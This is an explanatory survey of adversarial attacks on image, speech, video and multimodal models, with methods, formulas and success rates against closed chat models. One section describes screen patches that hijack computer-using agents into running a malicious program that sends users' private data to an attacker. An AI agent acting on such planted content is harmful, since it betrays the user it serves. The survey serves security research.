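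*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. At each step, the attack picks a square at a random position, changes the values inside it by the maximum amount allowed and queries the model. It keeps the change if the result improves. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule.

According to *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), the attack measures improvement by the correct class's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong class, the same kind of difference that Carlini and Wagner used. The square shape suits networks with convolutional filters, which process small blocks of neighbouring pixels, according to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022).

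Andriushchenko and colleagues report that, for untargeted attacks on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget, the best earlier method needed on average 1.8 to 3 times as many queries as theirs. They also found that their method could beat white-box attacks on some standard benchmarks, and it later did so on one of the defences that Croce and Hein tested.

### Attacks that see only the label

The Boundary Attack needs only the model's predicted label, not its scores. It starts from a picture that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original image in small steps. Each step combines a random sideways move with a move closer to the original, and the attack keeps the step only if the label is still wrong. The picture therefore travels along the class boundary until it looks much like the original.

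This is slow because each answer is only a yes or a no. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to estimate a direction from such answers. An untargeted attack goes roughly as follows, in the description given by *Back in Black* (2021):

1. Add random noise to the original until the label changes.
2. Search between the original and the noisy picture for the point where the label changes, halving the interval each time. Ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its length.
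3. At that point, add many small random patterns and ask for the label each time. Patterns that produce a wrong label count positively, the others negatively, and their average points away from the correct class.
4. Take a step in that direction, then search for the boundary again.

The estimate only works at the boundary, because anywhere else a small change leaves the label as it was and the attacker learns nothing. Chen and colleagues found that their attack needed significantly fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks. *Back in Black* reports that their attack also did better than the Boundary Attack against several defences on MNIST when both used the same number of queries.

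The table compares what the methods need for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Method | What the target must return | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Nothing | None before the finished picture |
| Slope of every single value | Probabilities | 301,056 per gradient |
| 50 random patterns | Probabilities | 100 per rough gradient |
| Square Attack | Probabilities | One per attempted change; AutoAttack stops at 5,000 |
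| Boundary Attack | A label | One per attempted step |
| HopSkipJump | A label | About 10 per boundary search, plus one per random pattern |

At an illustrative price of a tenth of a cent per query, 5,000 queries cost $5 per picture, and measuring the slope of every value costs about $300 for a single step. Queries can also reveal the attack, because a provider can search its logs for thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account. A transfer attack avoids both problems. It also suits chat models, which usually reply in sentences and don't list a probability for each class. Most of the recent work on closed models uses transfer attacks.

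### Early tests on commercial services

Papernot and colleagues attacked models hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind in 2016. According to Liu and colleagues, Papernot's team generated pictures, had the hosted model label them, trained a surrogate model on those labels and attacked the surrogate. However, the team had itself supplied the hosted models' training data, and the tasks were small, such as recognizing handwritten digits.

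Liu and colleagues then attacked Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its model, training data or full list of labels. Clarifai labelled all 100 original photographs correctly, but most of the untargeted adversarial examples fooled it. Of the targeted examples computed on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the real content, but only 18% received labels close to the chosen one. With VGG-16 as the only surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai gave the labels "Buddha", "gold" and "temple" to a picture of rose hips altered to be classified as a stupa, a Buddhist monument.

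This was good evidence that hiding the model and data doesn't protect a service. It is weaker evidence about invisible attacks, because the test reused the heavily altered pictures from the laboratory test and the researchers judged by eye which labels were close enough.

### The claim of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1

Early attacks on chat models that accept images had low success rates. In 2023, an attack by Dong and colleagues on Google's chatbot Bard succeeded 22% of the time. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, claimed success rates above 90% against three OpenAI models.

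M-Attack uses a second picture as its target because a chat model has no fixed list of labels. For example, the attacker may want the model to describe a photograph of a dog as if it were a chosen photograph of a child eating cake. The surrogates are three versions of CLIP, an openly available model that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. At each step, the attack takes a random crop covering at least half of each picture and enlarges both crops to full size. It then changes the first picture to make the embeddings of the two crops more alike. After 300 steps with a budget of 16/255, the attacker sends the result to the chat model.

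The random crops were essential. When Li and colleagues matched whole pictures instead, the embeddings became more similar on the surrogates, but the attack transferred worst. When earlier attacks failed, about 20% of the replies described the picture with words like "blurry" or "abstract". The chat models had detected a disturbance without identifying any particular content in it, and the crops gave the perturbation more recognisable detail.

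To score an attack, the researchers asked the chat model to describe the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. On 100 pictures, the attack's success rate was 95% against both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% against o1 and 78% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

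The claim is true by this measure, but the measure is lenient. The judging model's instructions assign scores from 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that differ but share a general theme. In a larger test on 1,000 pictures, the success rate on GPT-4o was 87% at a threshold of 0.3, 61% at 0.5, 40% at 0.7 and 6% at 0.9. A second measure used keywords that people wrote for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's description matched at least one keyword for 82% of the pictures and all of them for 13%. The attack therefore usually led GPT-4o to describe something related to the target, but seldom the whole target.

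The perturbation limit of 16/255 is four times the usual one for ImageNet. The success rate on GPT-4o was still 82% at 8/255, but it fell to 26% at 4/255.

Reasoning before answering did little to protect o1 from the attack. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning models share their vision component with ordinary models and reason only about the text that follows. In a later test, OpenAI's o3 sometimes zoomed in on a suspicious area and described it as uncertain, but still gave an answer close to the attacker's target.

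### Tests on models released since

OpenAI has since retired or replaced the models in that test, and several groups have repeated the attack on newer ones. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) compares it with a new method, PRAF-Attack, which also matches features from the middle layers of the surrogates. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) present IAU-FOA, which matches small parts of the two pictures with each other and varies the brightness and colour balance during the attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) improved M-Attack. They found that two overlapping crops of the same picture give almost unrelated gradients,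 so M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops at each step.

All the percentages below come from tests on 1,000 image pairs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. A dash means the test did not include M-Attack.

| Model | Similarity threshold | M-Attack (2025) | Newer attack (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 68.1 | 92.5 (PRAF-Attack) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.5 | 23.0 | 60.8 (PRAF-Attack) |
| Claude 4.7 | 0.5 | 52.7 | 76.5 (PRAF-Attack) |
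| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 28.5 | 69.6 (IAU-FOA) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 53.5 | 82.2 (IAU-FOA) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5 | – | 61.4 (IAU-FOA) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | – | 75.6 (IAU-FOA) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.5 | – | 81.2 (IAU-FOA) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.3 | 28 | 53 (M-Attack-V2) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 | 26 | 52 (M-Attack-V2) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.3 | 72 | 88 (M-Attack-V2) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.3 | 87 | 97 (M-Attack-V2) |

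The original attack has become much less effective against OpenAI's models, and the GPT-6 models resist it even at the lenient threshold, but it has become more effective against Anthropic's. At a threshold of 0.3 and on 100 pictures, M-Attack succeeded on 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Zhao and colleagues got 85% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. They used a different judging model, which could explain some of the gap but hardly all of it. A plausible explanation is that transfer depends on how closely a product's vision component resembles the surrogates, and that this resemblance changes between versions for reasons unrelated to security, but the companies don't publish enough to check this.

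Newer attacks have recovered much of the effectiveness that earlier attacks had lost, and they don't need specialized hardware. A reduced version of M-Attack-V2, with two crops per step, took about 24 seconds per image on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

The large tests agree fairly well. For M-Attack on GPT-5.4, one gave 23.0% and another 21.9%. Tests on 100 pictures are much less reliable. Zhao and colleagues report 60% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra in their main comparison, and 68% and 69% elsewhere with what appear to be the same settings. For the smaller GPT-6 Luna, the corresponding figures are 76%, 58% and 72%. A new attack that beats an old one by ten points on 100 pictures may therefore not be better.

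The perturbations are also not quite invisible at this budget. Zhao and colleagues showed people 25 attacked and 25 untouched pictures and asked them to identify the attacked ones. The participants spotted 42% of these at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255, and they rarely suspected an untouched picture. People who aren't looking for an attack would presumably miss more. Smaller budgets also reduced the success rate on GPT-6 Astra, to 44% at 8/255 and 13% at 4/255.

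An attacker can save effort by reusing one perturbation on many pictures, as with the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports a 61.7% success rate on GPT-4o for pictures not used to compute the perturbation, compared with 38.0% for an older universal method.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that success rates may also shift when providers update their models. An attacker therefore cannot be sure that a picture prepared in advance still works without first sending it to the provider as a test.

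### From wrong descriptions to wrong actions

In the tests above, the chat model only had to describe a picture in one short sentence. Other attackers use images to make a chat model answer requests it would normally refuse. *PHANTOM* (2026) is a large dataset of such attacks. The method that worked best on almost every model largely failed on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were particularly vulnerable to a different method.

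The consequences are more serious when the model controls a computer. A computer-using agent takes a screenshot, interprets it, and then clicks, types or runs commands to carry out the user's request. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered a region of the screen so that an agent that captured it would carry out harmful actions chosen by the attacker. In their example, the agent runs a malicious program that sends the user's private data to the attacker. The user's request is harmless, and the attacker does not alter it.

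An attacker cannot know what the user will ask or how the windows will be arranged, so a patch that works on only one screenshot is of little use. Aichberger and colleagues report that their patches worked across different requests and screen layouts and could hijack more than one agent. A screenshot copies the screen's pixels directly, so the attacker avoids the difficulties of a printed sticker.

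An attack that hijacks a commercial agent is probably harder to transfer than one that misleads it about a photograph, so this result and the success rates on closed chat models don't establish how easily such agents can be hijacked. A description counts as a success if it has roughly the subject the attacker wanted, while a harmful command usually has to be exact. Even a single chosen label transfers much less readily than an arbitrary error, so an exact sequence of commands should be harder still to transfer to a model the attacker has never seen, though the caption tests don't measure this. But an agent takes many screenshots and can act on each of them, so an attacker may get many attempts and need only one to work.

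## Attacks on speech and speaker recognition

A speech recogniser returns a sequence of words instead of one label, so an attacker who wants a particular command has to get the whole sequence right. The input is a waveform, and the network's output at each moment can also depend on earlier sounds. Whether anyone notices the change to the audio depends on human hearing, which the norms used for images describe poorly. According to *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, a 2020 overview of attacks on voice systems, a change with a small ℓ2 norm can still sound jarring.

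### A loss for whole sentences

Before 2018, the best targeted attack on speech recognition could only produce phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner removed that limit in their attack on DeepSpeech, which outputs character probabilities frame by frame. Many different sequences of characters and blanks reduce to the same phrase, and each of these sequences is an alignment. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which DeepSpeech also uses in training, adds up the probabilities of all the alignments of the target phrase t:

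CTC(x, t) = −log Σ_π Πᵢ pᵢ(πᵢ).

Here π is one alignment of t, and pᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability of its character at frame i. Suppose a recording has three frames and the target is "ab". With a dash for the blank, the five alignments are aab, abb, a–b, –ab and ab–. If "a" has probabilities of 80%, 30% and 10% in the three frames, "b" has 10%, 30% and 80%, and the blank has the rest, the alignment probabilities sum to 68.8% and the loss is 0.37. A real recording has far too many alignments to list, but dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently.

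The attack then solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, t), with dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ,

where dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(peak of δ / peak of x).

A perturbation whose peak is 1% of the recording's peak is at −40 dB, and one whose peak is 10% is at −20 dB. The attacker starts with a high limit τ, finds a perturbation that produces the phrase, then lowers τ and repeats until the search finds no solution.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten incorrect target phrases for each. They obtained the exact target phrase every time, with a mean perturbation of −31 dB. Each extra character in the target increased the perturbation by about 0.1 dB. One attack took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per recording when they ran ten at once.

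The CTC loss is slightly wasteful because it keeps strengthening letters that are already right. In a second stage, Carlini and Wagner kept the alignment found in the first and penalised only the frames where another character still scored higher than the target. They also weighted each frame separately because some characters are harder to produce than others. This made the perturbation quieter, but it guaranteed the exact phrase only for a decoder that picks the most likely character in each frame. A decoder that compares several candidate transcriptions often returned only something close to the target phrase.

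Some goals need much louder perturbations than others:

| Attacker's goal | Mean perturbation | Share of the recording's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Speech transcribed as nothing | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |
| Speech transcribed as a chosen phrase, second-stage loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Speech transcribed as a chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Classical music transcribed as a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
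| Text at 50 characters per second, the maximum | −18 dB | 13% |

The easiest attack is to make the system transcribe speech as silence, which helps explain why Carlini and Wagner found longer recordings easier to attack. In a long recording, the attacker can suppress the sounds that don't fit the target phrase and keep those that do, whereas a short recording may lack sounds that the phrase needs.

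The single-step fast gradient sign method could garble a transcription but not produce a chosen phrase. It lowered the loss quickly at first and then stalled. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the non-linear steps between waveform and text, so the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for adversarial images does not apply well to targeted attacks on speech.

### Hiding a perturbation under louder sound

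A perturbation at −31 dB is quiet but audible. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, made attacks harder to hear by using frequency masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. They calculated what a listener would miss as follows:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or about an eighth of a second, and measure the energy at each of 1,025 frequencies.
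2. Find the maskers. These are peaks that a person could hear in a quiet room and that are the strongest in their neighbourhood.
3. Work out how far each masker hides other sounds on either side of its own frequency.
4. Combine these effects with the limit of hearing in silence. The result is a threshold for every frequency in every window.

The attack adds a penalty to the recogniser's loss:

minimise L(x + δ, t) + α · average over frequencies of max(level of δ − threshold, 0).

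If the threshold at one frequency is 40 dB, a 46 dB perturbation there adds 6 to the sum that is averaged, and a 30 dB perturbation adds nothing. The perturbation can therefore be fairly loud where the speech is even louder.

Minimising both terms from the start was difficult. Qin and colleagues first ran an ordinary attack with an ℓ∞ limit, then removed the limit and used only the masking penalty. They raised α when the recogniser still returned the target phrase and lowered it when the attack failed.

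All 1,000 attacks on Lingvo, a Google recogniser, produced the exact target sentence. Listeners with headphones reported noise in 23% of the attacked recordings, compared with 19% of the untouched ones and 66% of recordings attacked with Carlini and Wagner's method. The difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. When listeners heard both versions and chose the more natural one, they picked the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The perturbation is therefore hard to notice for someone who hears the recording once, but it is not strictly inaudible.

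Schönherr and colleagues hid perturbations in a similar way in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), but attacked Kaldi, a system that combined neural networks with older statistical methods.

### Silencing Whisper

Whisper, OpenAI's family of openly available speech models, writes its transcription one token at a time and stops when it produces an end-of-text marker. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for a sound that would make Whisper produce this marker first and so transcribe nothing.

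The attack puts a separate 0.64-second segment before the speech instead of adding a perturbation to it, so the attacker doesn't have to align the two. The optimiser adjusted the segment's 10,240 samples to maximise the probability of the end marker across a set of training recordings, and clipped every sample to between −0.02 and 0.02 after each step. The segment works on speech the attacker has never heard, just as the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues work on unseen images.

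Raina and colleagues trained one audio segment for each of eight Whisper models. On new recordings from the same collection of audiobooks, the segments made the models return no text 97.8% to 99.7% of the time, while a random segment had no effect. Without an attack, the transcriptions averaged about 18 words. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even then Whisper left out much of the text.

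The same segments made Whisper output no text for at least 92% of recordings from TED talks, BBC broadcasts and a collection of volunteers' voices. They were less effective when Whisper translated speech into English instead of transcribing it. The smallest multilingual model still output no text for at least 94% of recordings in each of four languages, but the medium one did so for only 10.5% of the French and 50.7% of the German recordings.

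An attacker could use such a segment to get hate speech past automatic moderation, and a speaker could use it to keep a private recording from being transcribed. Either would need to know which Whisper model was in use, because Raina and colleagues think a segment is unlikely to work on a model it wasn't trained for. Either could also train one segment to work on several known models. The segment probably sounds like a short burst of static. If it goes unnoticed, that would be because it is brief and quiet, not because it is hidden the way Qin and colleagues' perturbations are.

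### Models that combine sound with video and text

Newer models take sound as one of several inputs and can answer questions about it. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks on these models alongside attacks on ordinary recognisers, and includes a benchmark of audio attacks that covers GPT-4o. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes other 2025 work that produced universal sounds that affect a model only for certain speakers or content, and music that makes a speech translator output malicious text.

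Hussain and colleagues altered only the sound to attack models that take sound, video and a written question. They had full access to the models and computed one perturbation for many clips. They tried six losses, each aimed at a different part of the model, both separately and together. One loss lowers the probability of the correct answer. Another targets the audio encoder, which turns sound into an embedding, and pushes the altered sound's embedding away from the original's. Others draw the model's attention towards the sound or away from the video.

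The table gives the share of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones. The researchers computed the perturbations on clips from AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos.

| Loss | AVQA | Questions about musical performances |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 10.3% | 10.7% |
| Audio encoder | 89.1% | 12.9% |
| More attention to sound | 56.2% | 9.8% |
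| All six together | 96.0% | 13.8% |

The combined attack reduced VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on AVQA from 95.6% to 3.9%, while the model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. A program that relied on that confidence to spot errors would miss most of them.

The 96% figure needs two qualifications. First, the perturbation was loud. Hussain and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of −6.2 dB for the combined attack, so the perturbation had about four times the energy of the original sound. In the encoder attack, it had about one and a half times the energy. They call some of their attacks perceptually small, based partly on an image-similarity measure applied to pictures of the sound's frequencies, but any listener could tell these clips from the originals.

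Second, the high figures come from one model. The researchers also attacked Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni with the loss that lowers the probability of the correct answer, and succeeded on only 5.1% and 4.4% of the questions, even with full access. Perturbations made for VideoLLaMA2 with this loss succeeded on 4.6% and 3.6% of questions on the two Qwen models, and the researchers conclude that attacks transfer poorly between the three models. But the same perturbations succeeded on only 10.3% of questions on VideoLLaMA2 itself, so the rates on the Qwen models would have been low even if the attacks had transferred well.

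*SoundBreak* shows that a model can fail on a question about a video when only the video's soundtrack has changed. All the tests used digital files, so the results don't establish that sound from a loudspeaker in the room could cause the same failures.

### Making one voice pass as another

Speaker identification picks out who is talking from a set of known people. Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be, such as a particular bank customer. A typical verification system turns the recording into an embedding and compares it with one stored when the customer enrolled. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the caller.

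An attacker with full access can run the same kind of optimisation as before:

maximise cos( f(x + δ), e ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f is the network that computes embeddings, e is the customer's stored embedding, and cos is a measure of similarity that is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the attacker's own voice scores 0.1. Each step of projected gradient descent changes the waveform a little to raise the score, and the attack succeeds once it passes 0.6. The attacker still sounds like himself to a person. If he doesn't have the stored embedding, he can compute a substitute from a recording of the customer. A cloned voice is a different kind of attack, since it sounds like the customer to people as well, and detectors of synthetic speech look for traces of the cloning.

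There is much less research on speaker recognition than on transcription. The 2020 overview found only a handful of attacks on speaker recognition, but argues that attacks on speech recognisers can generally be reused because both kinds of system process sound through similar stages. That argument is strong for attacks on an early stage that the two systems share. Two such attacks, which exploit differences between the human ear and the software that extracts features from sound, worked on both. The argument is much weaker for an attack computed from the probabilities of particular letters, because there is no reason to expect it to move a speaker's embedding towards anyone else's. Several teams surveyed for the overview, including Carlini and Wagner, expected their attacks not to work on speaker identification.

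Wen and colleagues list two later attacks specific to speaker recognition. One requires full access to the model and uses a generative model to produce perturbations quickly, including universal ones. The other, SMACK, needs no access to the model's internals and makes changes meant to sound natural.

### Why a chosen sentence rarely transfers

Attacking a closed voice assistant takes either many queries or a transfer attack. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a speech classifier without using its internals and got the label they wanted 87% of the time. In their listening test, the added noise left what people heard unchanged in 89% of cases. But according to the 2020 overview, attacks that only query the model had worked on single words rather than sentences, and each took hundreds of thousands of queries.

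Transfer between models looked even less promising. The overview reports that targeted attacks failed to transfer even when the surrogate and the target had the same design, training data and random seed. It attributes this to small unpredictable differences in how graphics cards carry out the training. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which none of more than 17,000 adversarial examples made for one DeepSpeech model worked on any of nine others. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites a failure to transfer between DeepSpeech2 models that differed only in their random seed.

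These failures don't occur with all recognisers. According to the 2021 study, the DeepSpeech attacks had fitted one model too closely. In its experiments, which used more robust perturbations at a moderate noise level, five of ten commands transferred to other models.

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, gave stronger evidence against a general rule. They studied recognisers with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns first from untranscribed recordings and then from transcribed speech. They computed attacks on two such networks at once, used a third to decide when to stop, and tested 85 altered recordings on 12 other networks. The perturbation had about a thousandth of the speech's energy.

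| Pretraining of the target network | Networks | Chosen words produced | Original words lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, on the same kind of audiobook data as the surrogates | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| Self-supervised, on other or more varied data | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| None of this kind | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The figures for chosen words are more lenient than Carlini and Wagner's because they measure how much of the sentence matched the target. A score of 81% means roughly that four words in five were correct, and a command with one wrong word may do nothing. The last column shows that ruining a transcription is much easier than controlling it.

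Olivier and colleagues then compared networks of the same design with and without the pretraining, and transfer largely disappeared without it. They suggest that a targeted attack transfers only when two networks respond to many of the same features of the sound, and that self-supervised training makes this more likely. Self-supervised training had improved the recognisers' accuracy, but it also made them easier to attack without access to their internals.

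There is good evidence that targeted attacks transfer poorly for older recognisers and between networks trained in different ways. Relying on poor transfer would be risky for a product built on an openly available pretrained model, since an attacker could use the same model as the surrogate.

### From the loudspeaker to the microphone

Carlini and Wagner's perturbations stopped working when they played the recordings aloud. Even adding a little random noise to the file could remove the effect. They could make an attack withstand such noise if the perturbation was about 10 dB louder, and MP3 compression if it was about 15 dB louder. Playing a recording in a room adds noise, but the loudspeaker and microphone also change the balance of frequencies, and echoes mix the sound with delayed copies of itself.

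Suppose one echo arrives a hundredth of a second late at 40% of the original strength. At 16,000 samples per second, each recorded sample is then

yₙ = xₙ + 0.4 · xₙ₋₁₆₀.

The attacker chooses each value of the perturbation for a specific point in the waveform, but an echo adds a value chosen for a different point. A real room produces many echoes, which engineers describe with an impulse response, the pattern a microphone would record after a single sharp click.

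Qin and colleagues trained their attack using 1,000 simulated rooms with varying dimensions, echo times and positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and computed an impulse response for each. At every step, the attack passed the altered recording through a randomly chosen room before computing the gradient. The perturbation therefore had to work across many rooms, much as the random crops in M-Attack force a perturbation to work across many views of a picture.

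In 100 new simulated rooms, neither Carlini and Wagner's attack nor the well-hidden version succeeded at all. The version trained on simulated rooms produced the exact target sentence 63% of the time, or 65% with a louder perturbation. Adding the masking penalty reduced the success rate to about 50%, and 19% of the examples could not be hidden in this way without losing robustness.

Robustness also made the perturbation easier to hear. Listeners noticed noise in 83% of the recordings made with both room training and masking, compared with 6% of the clean recordings in the same test. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that even these attacks did not fully work through a real loudspeaker and microphone.

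The 2020 overview includes four attacks by other teams on real equipment. Yakura and Sakuma's attack took 18 hours to compute, while Devil's Whisper needed about 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours. CommanderSong hides commands in songs, and an attack by Abdullah and colleagues turns commands into noise within seconds.

| Attack | What people hear | Access to the model | Systems attacked | Approximate greatest distance |
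|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma | Altered speech or music | Full | 1 | 0.5 m |
| CommanderSong | An altered song | Full | 2 | 1.5 m |
| Devil's Whisper | Altered speech or music | Outputs only | 3 | 2 m |
| Abdullah and colleagues | Noise | Outputs only | 12 | 0.3 m |

These are the greatest distances tested, so the 2 metres for Devil's Whisper doesn't mean that it worked every time at that distance. They are also short for an ordinary home. According to the overview, the average American room is 11 by 16 feet, so a loudspeaker in the opposite corner would be about 6 metres away. Qin and colleagues add that Yakura and Sakuma's method worked well only on phrases of two or three words, and that one perturbation was louder than the original recording.

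Wen and colleagues list an attack called Occam, which works in the physical world against commercial speech services, and another called AdvReverb, which makes the perturbation resemble the natural echo people expect in a room. Hussain and colleagues report that a 2025 attack by Sadasivan and colleagues on a language model that accepts sound remained effective over the air despite noise and echo.

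### Ultrasound and laser light

Two well-known attacks send commands to voice assistants by exploiting the microphone, which picks up a signal that no person in the room can hear. The recognition model transcribes the command correctly.

DolphinAttack (Zhang et al., 2017) uses ultrasound, which is above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing, to send commands to a voice assistant. The attacker varies the strength of an ultrasonic tone to follow the waveform of a spoken command. Because a microphone's response is slightly out of proportion to the sound pressure, it recreates the command at ordinary speech frequencies, and the assistant's software receives what looks like normal speech. Light Commands instead uses a laser beam whose brightness follows the waveform. The light makes the microphone produce an electrical signal as if sound had reached it.

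The overview lists DolphinAttack, which uses ultrasound, against nine voice systems at up to about 1.5 metres, and Light Commands, which uses a laser, against four at up to about 110 metres. The laser could reach a device through a window from another building, but the attacker needs a clear line of sight and has to aim it at the microphone. According to *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, an attacker using ultrasound has to tailor the signal to a specific microphone using recordings made with it, and the result may differ on another microphone.

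Both attacks transfer between recognition models far better than perturbations do, because the model receives an ordinary command. For the same reason, training the model to resist adversarial examples would do little to stop them. According to the overview, software cannot filter out the ultrasonic commands, because the microphone has already shifted them into the audible range, although the shift may leave traces that reveal the attack.

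## Attacks on video recognition and on detectors of synthetic media

An action recogniser takes a short clip and returns a label such as "ironing" or "juggling balls". It has to combine many frames, because a still picture of a hand near a mouth could show someone eating or applying lipstick. Some networks analyse each frame separately and pass the results to a second network with a memory. Others, such as I3D, apply their filters across height, width and time at once. In both designs, a change to one frame can affect how the network processes the others, so an attacker can choose when to alter the video as well as where.

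### Altering only a few frames

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, tested how few frames an attacker with full access needs to change. They penalised the sum of the lengths of the changes to each frame:

‖δ₁‖₂ + ‖δ₂‖₂ + … + ‖δ_T‖₂,

where δₜ is the change to frame t and T is the number of frames. Suppose a perturbation has length 4 and sits in one frame. Spreading it over four frames, with length 2 in each, leaves the overall ℓ2 length at 4 but doubles this sum to 8. The optimiser therefore concentrates the changes in a few frames. The researchers also ran the attack with changes allowed only in the first frames of the clip.

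| Frames altered, out of 40 | Videos misclassified | Mean perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The network's memory carried the error into unaltered frames. The effect can fade, and in one example clip the network labelled the last four frames correctly again. Altering fewer frames required much larger changes.

*Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) reports success rates of 99.5% to 100% on I3D with one altered frame. The attack both distorted the frame's geometry and added noise, and its designers measured the result by visual similarity instead of a norm, so the two single-frame results aren't directly comparable.

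### Live video with an unknown starting point

An attacker can work out where each clip begins in a stored file, but not in a live camera stream that the system cuts into overlapping clips. Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, measured how much this matters for C3D, a network that reads 16 frames at a time, by computing ordinary perturbations for the same frame at different positions in a clip. The perturbations for the fifth and ninth positions had an average correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean they were identical.

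Li and colleagues instead trained one universal perturbation of 16 frames that repeats in a loop and works from any starting point. They also wanted it to hide only one activity, because a system that suddenly mislabelled everybody would attract attention. For a perturbation p and a shift of o frames, they minimised

λ · Σ(target activity) −log[1 − q(x + roll(p, o))] + Σ(other activities) −log q(x + roll(p, o)).

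Here q is the probability of the correct label, and "roll" moves the last o frames of the perturbation to the front. The first sum shrinks as the network stops recognising the target activity, and the second shrinks as it recognises the other activities more confidently. λ sets the weight of the first sum.

Li and colleagues made C3D misclassify over 80% of the clips of the target activity with changes of at most 10 brightness levels, while it still recognised other activities relatively well. They got this result for both everyday actions and hand gestures. On some videos, a single pattern repeated on every frame was enough.

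The attacker in this experiment knows the model and can alter the video stream through malware or by intercepting the connection. An attacker with that much control could simply replay old footage, which would fool the human guards too.

### A flickering light

In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) used a perturbation with no spatial pattern. They shifted the colour of the whole frame by the same amount and varied that shift over time. A 90-frame clip for I3D contains about 13.5 million values, but the attacker chooses only 270, one each for red, green and blue in every frame.

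A flicker computed separately for each video fooled I3D every time, with an average change of 1% of the brightness range. The researchers found that a smooth flicker can be harder to notice than a rough one even when its changes are larger. A single flicker used for all videos needed an average change of 15.5% and fooled I3D on 93% of them. Training that flicker to work from any starting point reduced its success rate to 83.1%.

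Strong flicker of any kind disrupts these networks, so the attack needs to be compared with random flicker. The table shows the percentage of videos they misclassify when the colour can shift by up to 20% of the range (51 brightness levels).

| Network | Flicker computed for this network | Best random flicker | Best flicker computed for another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 93.0 | 48.0 | – |
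| R(2+1)D | 79.0 | 42.0 | 58.5 |
| R3D | 90.3 | 57.6 | 74.6 |
| MC3 | 77.1 | 47.1 | 60.7 |

The attack transfers between networks, as Pony and colleagues conclude, but its advantage over random flicker is only 14 to 17 percentage points.

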